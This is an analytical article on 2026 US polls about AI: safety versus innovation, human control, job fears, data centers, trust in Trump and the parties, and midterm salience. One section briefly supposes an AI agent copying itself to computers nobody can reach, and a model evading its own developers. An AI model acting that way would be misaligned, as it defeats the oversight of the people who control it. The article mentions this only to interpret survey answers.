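The publisher of these results doesn't say who paid for the survey or which firm carried it out. The layout and much of the wording match AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), which reports the AI Policy Institute's June survey. But Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), which reports the advocacy group's November 2025 survey, has almost the same format. The two groups may have hired the same polling firm, so the sponsor remains unknown, which is a reason for some caution.

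The sample is also weaker than AP-NORC's. It came from web panels, which usually consist of volunteers, but the stated margin of error of 4 points was calculated as if the sample were random. The pollster weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and an attention check. The poll also covered likely voters rather than all adults.

Even so, these problems can't plausibly have reversed the result. Safety led innovation by 64 points, so about a third of the electorate would have to switch from safety to innovation to produce a tie.

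Trump called the fear of AI a hoax on September 14, the day before the survey began, and the voters answered two questions about him before this one. Republicans still chose safety over innovation by four to one. They were 7 points less likely than Democrats to choose safety, but that difference is within the margin of error, which is about 8 points if each party made up a little over a third of the sample.

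Most Republicans put safety first, but they may not have seen that as conflicting with their support for Trump. When the same voters were asked whether Trump prioritizes innovation or safety more, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Among all likely voters, 55% said innovation and 13% said safety.

A Fox News poll in May used different wording and found a similar preference. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that registered voters thought protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation. In the same poll, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said very urgent.

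"Safety" and "the public interest" are easy to choose, though. Hardly anyone is against safety, and voters could take it to mean protection from fraud, from chatbots that harm children or from human extinction. "Innovation" is abstract, and a specific benefit such as a new cancer drug might have attracted more support. A voter who picks safety also hasn't said whether it would be worth waiting one extra year for that drug, or ten. The survey is good evidence of which aim people would put first, but not of how much of the other they would give up for it.

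A forced choice can also separate aims that get equal ratings. AP-NORC's respondents gave their top two aims, human control and protecting workers, about equal ratings. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy think tank, made voters choose whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control. They leaned toward the economy. People's biggest worry may not be what they want the government to put first, since they may think the government is better placed to prevent something else. But the result is a reason not to assume that AP-NORC's respondents would pick control over protecting workers if they could choose only one.

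### From a goal to a policy

Even if human control still came first, that wouldn't tell a member of Congress what to vote for, because almost nobody opposes that goal. Amodei, who wants to slow down, and Huang and Trump, who don't, could all call it extremely important. They disagree about how to keep control and whether anyone is about to lose it.

At least four kinds of policy could serve the goal, and they work in different ways:

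- Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. The government can stop a dangerous model in advance, but only if officials can recognize one, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.
- Under a testing requirement, a company has to check its models for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders do so, and report what they find. This produces information that nobody would otherwise have. Unless someone also has the power to act on a bad result, the company can still release the model.
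- Under liability, no one needs permission, but a company has to pay for the harm its models cause. That gives it a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand the technology. It works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, and not at all for one that leaves nobody to sue.
- Under a pause, companies stop building more powerful models until they meet some condition, such as proof that the models are safe. It gives safety researchers the most time, but it also delays the benefits, and other countries may carry on.

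A person can say that human control is extremely important and, without contradiction, support any one of these policies while opposing the other three. Someone who distrusts federal agencies might prefer liability to licensing. Someone who believes that Chinese AI would be harder to control than American AI might oppose a pause because they value human control. A person could also support none of the policies if they think companies already have enough reason to keep control of their own products.

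Ortutay and Sanders describe the aim as the government ensuring that AI "stays under human control", without specifying whether the humans are officials, company executives or the people using the system. Some of the roughly two in ten who gave this aim a lower rating may still have thought it somewhat important, and others may have wanted human control very much but not wanted the government to ensure it.

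Polls find much less agreement about means than about goals. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favored careful development, but they split over who should oversee AI. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. Oversight by the industry, the most common choice, would rule out licensing and probably most of the other policies. Opinions may have shifted since the July cyberattack and the September resignations, but a consensus would require a large shift.

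Some specific policies are popular. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% backed independent safety standards, a proposal closer to a law than "human control" is. It resembles a testing requirement more than it does the other three policies. But it doesn't specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them, and companies and legislators are most likely to fight over those details.

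Support was much lower for the strictest option in the same poll, as only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Setting that beside AP-NORC's result, which came from a different sample in the same month, at least half of adults seem to think human control is highly important without choosing a stop:

80 − 30 = 50%

Neither an organization that wants a pause nor a company that wants no government interference can therefore count AP-NORC's eight in ten as supporters, though both could truthfully say they share the public's top priority.

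### The low rating for competition with China

The aims at the bottom of the list may be more informative than those at the top. Respondents could call every aim very important, so a low rating needs some explanation. More than half of adults didn't call competition with China very important, even though they could have given control and workers the same rating.

Competition came last of the six items on AP-NORC's list. It should have ranked near the top if most Americans thought the race with China should decide how the government treats AI. That race is the main argument against slowing down, which Trump has made and Amodei has partly accepted.

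In Fortune's copy of the AP story, Utah teacher Stephanie Stewart said she didn't see why other countries' work on AI means "we have to do it" too. She thought the US could be more humane about it.

Republicans rated competition higher, but probably not as high as control. Suppose that 47% of all adults called competition highly important and that Republicans were 40% of the sample after weighting. For Republicans to have rated it at 80%, about the same as control, the average for everyone else would have to be

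(47 − 0.4 × 80) / 0.6 = 25%

A 55-point gap would have been the poll's most striking result, and neither Labow nor Ortutay and Sanders mention anything like it. So even among Republicans, the aim Trump uses to argue against a slowdown very likely ranks below the aim that supporters of a slowdown appeal to.

In the Reuters poll and the December Fox poll, large majorities also chose safe or careful development over staying ahead of other countries.

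Politico, however, stated the downside of slowing down more bluntly in a mid-September poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet the same people were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries.

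These results conflict less than they seem to. "Competing with China" can sound like a contest over trade or prestige, which a person may find unimportant while the US is comfortably ahead. "Falling behind" suggests a loss that leaves the US facing a China with more powerful AI. Someone could give competition a low rating, prefer safety to keeping a lead, and still hesitate when a pollster says that prioritizing safety might put the US in second place.

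AP-NORC's result is therefore good evidence that most people don't see beating China as a leading purpose of AI policy. It is weaker evidence about how they would react to a slowdown that let China overtake the US. Opponents of a slowdown would say it does exactly that, and the Politico poll suggests that they would persuade many of the people who rated competition low. Supporters would answer that the US could slow down and still stay ahead, or that China could agree to slow down too. A pollster could test both arguments by asking a random half of a sample about a slowdown by the US alone, and the other half about one that China had also agreed to.

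## Human control, jobs and data centers in other surveys

AP-NORC found that most people want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and limit environmental harm. It released nothing on what they think could go wrong, but surveys with narrower questions give some idea.

"Human control" is the vaguest of these aims. It can mean that a person makes the final decision about someone's job application, loan or medical care, even if AI helps. It can also mean that humanity keeps power over AI systems that may become far more capable than people. A society could have either without the other. A bank that lets software approve every loan still controls the software, because its managers can switch it off. Another bank could have a person approve every loan but lose control of an AI agent that copies itself to computers nobody at the bank can reach.

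### A person making the final decision

Americans have taken up AI quickly, but very few want it to make important decisions alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (September 2026) reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. So for each of these decisions, at least 62% of adults (72 − 10) had used AI but would not let it decide alone.

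Between 45% and 54%, though, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it do the same for parole. About half the public therefore objects to an employer using AI recommendations in hiring, even if a manager reviews every one.

The researchers surveyed 5,154 adult volunteers from online panels between July 5 and August 1. They weighted the sample by traits such as age, education and internet use, but not by party or past vote. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than average, so the true share who would let AI decide alone is probably even lower.

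AI's mistakes can't be the only reason people want a human in charge. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read people's medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 14% wanted a human alone and 81% wanted both.

A human who can overrule a more accurate AI may correct some of its errors, but will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Using both is more accurate than using the AI alone only if the human corrects more errors than they introduce.

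People were much more willing to have AI involved in reading scans than in the decisions Rutgers asked about. Reading a scan has a right answer, and patients usually want whatever helps find it. Deciding who gets a procedure first means weighing one patient's needs against another's, and many people may feel that only a person should do that, however good the software is.

Wariness of AI also seems to carry over from one use to another. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis.

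### Humanity keeping power over AI

People can want a human to approve loans without having thought about AI escaping control, so pollsters need to ask about that fear separately. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News found the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

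Quinnipiac's total of 73% is high partly because its question asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and even a person who puts the danger at one in a hundred could reasonably be concerned about that. Far fewer people think extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. YouGov's poll from almost the same days found a similar share, with 22% agreeing that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence.

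Quinnipiac asked its question after the September warnings, which may explain some of the difference between 27% and 73%. But in Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September, so most of the difference probably comes from the wording.

Even people who expect AI to end humanity rarely treat it as a leading political issue. In the poll Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but didn't list AI among their top two issues. That means about 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with 6% of all voters, so expecting extinction seems to have little effect on whether people call AI a top issue. They may think the danger is far off, or that no politician can prevent it. Some may have said "likely" without much thought.

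More people fear humans misusing AI than AI causing harm by itself. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic (2026) had surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and respondents also cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

This makes AP-NORC's result on human control harder to interpret, because an AI model that obeys a terrorist is still under human control. People whose main fear is misuse may still have called human control extremely important, perhaps because they took it to mean control by responsible people. But misuse and loss of control need different precautions. A company can make misuse harder by checking who its customers are and blocking dangerous requests. These measures do little about a model that evades its own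 developers, which calls for alignment research and testing inside the lab.

### What people expect to happen to jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Between May 13 and 15, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults how AI would affect the number of jobs available in the US. Of these, 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities.

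In the CBS poll, 78% said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, while 68% said they were trying to make people's tasks easier.

Anthropic asked about worry rather than expectations. It showed people aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel a list of 20 possible harms. They marked the ones that concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were about each on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, with 64% worried. Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second-lowest point, "somewhat worried", or higher, so the 64% includes both mild and severe worry.

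Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, because it sells AI to employers and proposes rules for its own industry. It mentioned those proposals when it announced the results. But the main finding on jobs is unflattering to an AI company, and Anthropic also reported that only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on its list.

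Anthropic's explanations for its survey results deserve more caution than the percentages. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may give people skills that make them harder to replace, or may show them what AI can't do. Either explanation would suit Anthropic, which wants more people to use AI at work. But people who feel secure in their jobs, or who like new technology, may be more willing to use AI in the first place. Education further complicates the link between use and worry. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those who had not gone beyond high school, even though the heaviest users of AI were disproportionately college graduates.

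Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. This relative decline doesn't show how many jobs AI destroyed, and it could partly reflect employment growth among other workers.

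Young people can lose out even without layoffs, because hiring can fall sharply while headcount barely changes. Suppose a company has 100 employees, ten of whom leave each year, and it normally hires ten replacements. If AI lets it manage with eight, its hiring falls by 20% but its headcount falls by only 2%. The two people who would have been hired are likely to be young, because people looking for a first job depend entirely on new openings.

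A general slump should affect jobs more and less exposed to AI alike, so a weak economy alone wouldn't explain the relative decline unless employers also tend to cut back first in the more exposed occupations in bad times. A decline among young workers in some occupations can't show whether AI has reduced the total number of jobs.

The payroll research can't settle whether the public is right, because CBS asked what AI will do, without giving a date, and payroll records cover only the past. People's expectations also don't closely follow those records. In the CBS poll, 57% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 70% of people aged 45 to 64, although the economists found the relative decline in employment among young workers. Quinnipiac found the opposite pattern by age, so the age gap may reflect the questions asked more than young people's views.

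### The environment and data centers

Concern about AI's effects on the environment has grown faster than almost any other worry about AI in these surveys. In a July 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), 53% were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from 41% in 2025, and the share who thought AI would hurt the environment more than help it rose from 33% to 47% (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*).

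The poll interviewed 3,424 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Even if the margin in 2025 was twice as large, the margin on the change would be

√(2.2² + 4.4²) = 4.9 points

so chance can't explain a 12-point rise. Unlike the September poll, this one combined AmeriSpeak members with volunteers from online panels. NORC adjusts for the differences between them, but the margin of error depends on that adjustment working.

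Democrats account for much of the increase. About two-thirds were highly concerned in 2026, up from about half, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). If Democrats made up 40% of the sample, their rise of roughly 17 points would add about 7 of the 12 points. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned in 2026. The gap between the parties has roughly doubled since 2025, when it was only 13 points, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Republicans must therefore have been in the high thirties in 2025 and have hardly moved.

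The share who were highly concerned rose even more steeply among adults under 30, from 38%, about the same as in other age groups, to 60%, the highest of any age group.

Only about three in ten people were highly concerned about the environmental effects of meat production or air travel. AI may worry more people because its data centers are new and visible, and because nobody knows how large they will become. Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told them that their water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", since one large site can strain a small town's supply.

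Much of the opposition to data centers has little to do with the environment in general, however. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) gives the shares of people who were highly concerned about particular local effects and who supported particular rules:

| Local effect of data centers | Highly concerned | Proposed rule | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 63% | Make data centers pay for upgrades to the power grid | 73% |
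| Water supplies | 57% | Make them use clean energy | 65% |
| Power outages | 53% | Limit how many companies can build | 62% |

More people were highly concerned about electricity prices than about AI's environmental effects, and the most popular rule is about who pays. This helps explain why most Republicans support limits on new data centers even though only about four in ten are highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment. A Republican who worries about electricity bills might rate "minimizing environmental harm" low on AP-NORC's list of aims and still want to stop a nearby data center.

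Opposition to data centers extends beyond people's own areas. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of people opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% four months earlier. In AP-NORC's poll, taken in the same weeks, 62% supported a limit on the total number of data centers. That share should have been far lower if people objected only to having one nearby.

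About half of respondents also told AP-NORC that data centers would be at least somewhat beneficial for technological advancement and for jobs. But only about a quarter thought they would be extremely or very beneficial for technology, and about two in ten thought so for jobs.

### Where the parties agree

The table shows how far apart the parties were on some of these questions. Annenberg's figures are for employed people only.

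| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | AI should have strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Anthropic | Worried about AI-induced job loss | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Anthropic | Government should be involved in AI | 79% | 68% | 11 |
| CBS News | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Worried about own job or hours | 50% | 32% | 18 |
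| Ramakrishnan and Sanders | Data centers should have to use clean energy | About 80% | 56% | About 24 |
| Ramakrishnan and Sanders | Highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment | About 67% | About 40% | About 27 |

Most Democrats and most Republicans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, want strict regulation and support limits on data centers. Both groups also strongly agree that data centers should pay for grid upgrades. They disagree more about how bad things are or will get. This fits AP-NORC's finding that Democrats and Republicans differ little in how they rate human control and protecting workers, but are 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast.

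Trust in AI follows the same pattern. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Yet the parties were still only five points apart on strict regulation.

Job loss looks like a shared worry in Anthropic's survey and a more divisive one in the other two. Anthropic's low threshold for "worried" probably explains some of the difference, because it counts a mildly worried Republican the same as a very worried Democrat. Anthropic says that people differed mostly in how strongly they held their views. The gap in Annenberg's survey may have more to do with work than with politics. Democrats are more likely to have college degrees and office jobs, and office jobs are the ones current AI can do best. Comparing Democrats and Republicans in the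 same occupation would show how much of the gap remains.

According to YouGov, 61% of liberals and about 45% of conservatives are now concerned that AI will end humanity. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned. The share of liberals has jumped since then, while the share of conservatives has stayed about the same.

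## Trust in Trump and the two parties on AI

Most adults want the government to keep AI under control, but few trust either party to deal with it. In the September poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Labow reports that 23% said the Democrats would do a better job, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

### Trump's rating on AI

The same 2,140 people also rated Trump on other things. The AI figures below come from Labow and from Ortutay and Sanders, and the rest from AP-NORC.

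| Trump's handling of | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| His job overall | 31% | 69% |
| AI | 31% | 67% |
| The economy | 26% | 73% |
| Immigration | 39% | 60% |

Trump's approval rating on AI was the same as his overall rating, which suggests that many people answered from their general view of him, perhaps because they hadn't followed AI policy. People can judge his handling of the economy and immigration from their grocery bills and years of news, and those ratings differ from his overall rating by five and eight points, respectively. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, because the same people gave all the ratings.

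An April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026) shows a similar pattern on China, another subject that few voters deal with directly. Trump's approval on China was 42%, the same as for his job overall, while his approval on other issues ranged from 28% on inflation to 53% on border security.

Many people also know little about what Trump has done on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to an October 1 to 5 survey had heard little or nothing about his executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

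Still, equal totals don't prove that people gave the same answer twice. If 10% of adults approved of Trump overall but not on AI, and another 10% approved of him on AI but not overall, both totals could still be 31%. AP-NORC could check by counting how many people gave the same answer to both questions. The match could also be a coincidence, since the ratings on the economy and immigration are 13 points apart and an unrelated AI rating might well have landed between them.

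Some people do judge the policy. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher, told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want".

It is tempting to connect the 67% who disapproved of Trump on AI with the 64% who said AI is developing too fast, since he opposes slowing down. But the overlap between those groups could be as small as

64 + 67 − 100 = 31%

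The overlap between people who said "too fast" and people who disapprove of Trump is probably much larger than the two totals alone can show, because Democrats were more likely to say "too fast" and surely more likely to disapprove of Trump.

### When people can say they aren't sure

In the AP-NORC poll, 98% of respondents either approved or disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Fewer gave an opinion in *Trump and AI*, the mid-September survey of likely voters that offered "not sure" as an answer. There, 19% approved of his handling of AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% weren't sure. Only 2% of the same voters were unsure about his overall job performance, while 37% approved and 61% disapproved.

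Most of the missing approval was among Republicans. 77% of them approved of Trump's job overall but only 40% of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. If the unsure Republicans had had to choose, and had approved of him at the same rate as Republicans do overall, his rating on AI among Republicans would have been

40 + 0.77 × 42 = 72%

which is close to the 77%. Doing the same for Democrats and independents brings approval among all likely voters to about 34%, if each party made up a little over a third of the sample. The "not sure" option can therefore account for most of the difference between 19% in this survey and 31% in AP-NORC's.

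The option also reveals a gap between Trump's ratings on AI and overall that AP-NORC's equal ratings may hide. Among voters who had an opinion, 27% approved of him on AI (19/71) and 38% approved of him overall (37/98). Part of that gap arises because Democrats, who nearly all disapprove of him, were much less likely to be unsure. But even among Republicans with an opinion, approval was 69% on AI, eight points lower than overall.

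A reasonable estimate is that 31% of people would side with Trump on AI if they had to answer, though fewer have made up their minds in his favor. A majority disapproved in both surveys.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found 33% approving and 52% disapproving in early October. The remaining 15% suggests that respondents could say they were unsure. Disapproval was the same as in the mid-September survey, but approval was 14 points higher. The two surveys came from different pollsters, so the rise may not be real. If it is, Trump's supporters may have made up their minds after he held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". Navigator's own surveys also found that the share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI rose from 47% in September to 54% in October.

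### Which party people trust

The Democrats' two-point lead in AP-NORC's poll means very little. With the poll's design effect of 1.9, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is

1.96 × √(1.9 × (0.23 + 0.21 − 0.02²) / 2,140) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

Besides the 39% who trusted neither party, nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even partisans were lukewarm. About half of Democrats and about half of Republicans trusted their own party more on AI, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. These figures allow a rough estimate for independents. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 40% of the sample after weighting, the share of independents who trusted neither party would be

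(39 − 0.8 × 30) / 0.2 = 75%

Rounding could move that figure by ten points or more either way, but independents must still have been far more likely than partisans to reject both parties.

Fox News's April poll result looks completely different because of the question's wording. In that poll, 51% of registered voters said the Democrats would do a better job on AI and 46% said the Republicans would. Interviewers asked which party would do a better job, "the Democrats or the Republicans", and offered no other answer. If someone said the parties were equal, the interviewer asked again, beginning "If you had to say one way or the other". After that, 1% still said "equal" and 2% said they didn't know.

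The two polls can both be right because Fox measured which party voters lean toward when they have to choose, while AP-NORC measured how many people trust one party more when they don't have to choose. AP-NORC's result would match Fox's if, of the 56% who named no single party, 28 points went to the Democrats (51 − 23) and 25 to the Republicans (46 − 21), with three left over. People with no strong preference would be expected to split about evenly like this. The different answer options could therefore explain the gap without any change of opinion, though this doesn't prove that they caused all of it, since the polls were five months apart and Fox interviewed only registered voters.

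Balara (2026) wrote in the Fox article *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that the result gave neither party a clear advantage. This is correct because the margin of error on a five-point lead in a sample of that size is about six points.

Axios was less careful in its headline, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). The article reports a New York Times/Siena poll, published on September 15, in which 42% of voters trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40% the Democrats. It acknowledges that the gap is within the margin of error, so the "edge" may not exist.

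Three other 2026 polls let people answer without choosing a party. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) surveyed 1,086 adult citizens in early June and included "both about the same" and "not sure" as answers. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a July Pew survey of 3,554 adults that asked which party people agreed with on AI policy. Navigator asked whether people trusted the Democrats or "Trump and Republicans". The last column of the table covers everyone who didn't pick a party.

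| Poll | Other answers | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | None offered | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| YouGov, June | About the same, not sure | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Neither | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild, September | Not reported | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September | Both equally, neither | 23% | 21% | 56% |
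| Navigator Research, October | Neither, unsure | 32% | 23% | 45% |

The share of respondents who trust the Democrats on AI ranges from 17% in YouGov's poll to 51% in Fox's, but the gap between the parties is never more than nine points.

Navigator found the only Democratic lead in the table that is clearly larger than chance would produce in a typical national sample. Trump's name may partly explain the lead, since someone who trusts neither party on AI but strongly dislikes Trump might pick the Democrats when the alternative is "Trump and Republicans".

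### Issue ownership

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters think it handles that issue better than its opponent does. John Petrocik set out the theory in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), building on work by Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie in the early 1980s. He argued that candidates win mostly by getting voters to think about the issues their party already owns, and much less by changing their minds about who would handle an issue better.

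In Petrocik's account, a party earns lasting ownership of an issue by paying attention to it over a long period, and the issue is usually one that matters to groups that support the party. On other matters, such as the state of the economy, a party holds only a short "lease". When things go badly under one party's president, the other party takes over the lease.

In Fox's past polls, the parties have kept their lead on some issues and lost it on others. The Democrats have led on healthcare in every Fox poll since 2001 except one, in July 2010, when the Republicans were ahead by a point. The Republicans have led on border security in every poll since 2006. On inflation, the Republicans led by 19 points in June 2022, when prices were rising fast under Joe Biden, but by April 2026, with Trump in office, the Democrats led by eight.

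Neither party has a long record on frontier AI, so lasting ownership would be surprising this early. A lease for the Democrats would not be, given that 67% of adults disapprove of what the president is doing about AI. Yet only 23% trust the Democrats more. Even if every one of those people also disapproved of Trump, that leaves

67 − 23 = 44%

of adults who disapprove of his handling of AI and still don't trust the Democrats more.

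Disapproval of Trump has helped the Democrats more on the economy than on AI. In the same set of interviews, 73% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of the economy, and about four in ten registered voters trusted the Democrats more on the issue, according to ABC News' *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (2026), an AP story. The comparison isn't exact, since registered voters are probably more willing than other adults to name a party.

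One likely reason is that the Democrats haven't given people much to trust. Rothschild says they stress the urgency of AI but lack a unified plan. The Republicans are also divided, but their president's position is clear.

### An open issue, or distrust of politicians

If neither party has a clear advantage in trust on AI, either could perhaps gain one. But people who say "neither" may distrust politicians in general, in which case a better AI policy wouldn't win them over.

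General distrust of both parties is common. In the September interviews, only about two in ten registered voters said that "able to solve important problems" described the Democratic Party extremely or very well, and about the same share said so of the Republican Party. *Few voters see either the Republican Party or the Democratic Party* (Labow, 2026) reports that 55% said the Republicans were not able to solve important problems and 48% said so of the Democrats.

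Distrust isn't the whole explanation, though, because the share of people who reject both parties varies by issue. The table compares AI with other issues in the same polls. It combines "about the same" and "not sure" for YouGov, and "neither" and "unsure" for Navigator.

| Poll | Named neither party on AI | Named neither party on other issues |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 39% | Cost of living 27% |
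| Pew Research Center (2026) | 51% | Environment 24%, education 25% |
| YouGov | 66% | Immigration 22%, economy 30% |
| Navigator Research | 44% | Immigration 20%, jobs and the economy 26% |

Among the other comparable issues in Pew Research Center (2026), the budget deficit has the highest figure, at 33%, which is 18 points below the figure for AI.

AP-NORC's comparison needs a check, because the 39% is for all adults and the 27% is for registered voters only. People who aren't registered probably trust the parties less, which would raise the figure for adults. But suppose they are a fifth of the population, and that registered voters were no more likely to say "neither" on AI than on the cost of living. The share of unregistered adults who said "neither" on AI would then have to be

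(39 − 0.8 × 27) / 0.2 = 87%

That is hard to believe, so registered voters must also have been more likely to reject both parties on AI.

Answers about the cost of living give a rough idea of how much of the 39% who said "neither" on AI reflects general distrust. If about 27% of adults would reject both parties on almost any issue, then about two-thirds of the "neither" answers on AI come from general distrust and a third from something about AI itself. With Pew's figures for the environment and education, the same method attributes about half to general distrust. Both estimates assume that the people who say "neither" on other issues also say it on AI. AP-NORC could test that directly, since it asked the same voters about both.

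AI therefore seems more open than most issues, but it is less open than the 39% suggests. Some people who reject both parties on AI in particular may also have good reasons that neither party can easily address. They may think the technology is too complicated for Congress, or that both parties are too close to AI companies.

YouGov's answer options separate these people better than AP-NORC's do. On AI, 34% weren't sure which party was better, compared with 14% on the economy and 12% on immigration. People who are unsure haven't ruled out either party. Another 32% said the parties were about the same, which could mean equally good, bad or vague.

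A party can also gain ground despite distrust. ABC News reports that in February about three in ten adults chose each party as better at handling the cost of living, but by September registered voters preferred the Democrats by 38% to 27%. Some of that change may come from polling registered voters instead of all adults. YouGov found a similar shift on inflation without changing the group it polled, with the Democrats moving from two points behind in an earlier round of *Party Handling of Issues* to ten points ahead in June.

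The same two YouGov surveys show almost no movement on AI. The Democrats went from 18% to 17% and the Republicans from 20% to 17%, while the share who weren't sure stayed at about a third. The Democrats were gaining on the issue of prices because people could see them rising and blame the party in power. Most voters had not yet had such a clear experience with AI, and both surveys came before the July cyberattack and the September warnings.

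## AI in the November 2026 elections

AP-NORC published its poll 26 days before the November 3 congressional elections. Democrats won control of the Senate and led the national House vote by about ten points. Most adults thought AI was developing too fast, but there is little sign that this opinion decided many votes for Congress.

### From an opinion to a vote

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Many Americans would like to stop changing the clocks twice a year, but hardly any choose a senator based on that issue. AP-NORC's question on the speed of AI development measured which side people take, not how much they care.

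Even a voter who cares a lot about AI may not vote differently because of it. AI changes a vote only if the candidates disagree about it, the voter knows they do, and the voter would otherwise have picked the other candidate. A lifelong Democrat who thinks AI is moving too fast and votes for the Democrat would have voted that way anyway. About as many people trusted the Republicans more on AI as trusted the Democrats more, so many voters who cared about it had no obvious party to choose.

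### How AI ranked against other issues

AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults between October 8 and 12, about a month after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% said the economy was one of the issues that mattered most to their vote, followed by the cost of living at 84%, health care at 69%, the war with Iran at 64% and AI at 35%.

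The 35% may be for registered voters rather than all adults. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), which seems to describe the same survey, gives 62% for the Iran war among all adults instead of 64%, a difference that hardly matters here.

Setting the 35% beside September's 64% gives a rough idea of how many people held the opinion without voting on it:

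64 − 35 = 29%

At least 29% of adults thought AI was developing too fast but did not count it among the most important issues in their vote. That is nearly half of everyone who said "too fast". The true share is probably higher, because some of the 35% who did count AI among their most important issues must have been happy with its pace or wanted it to go faster.

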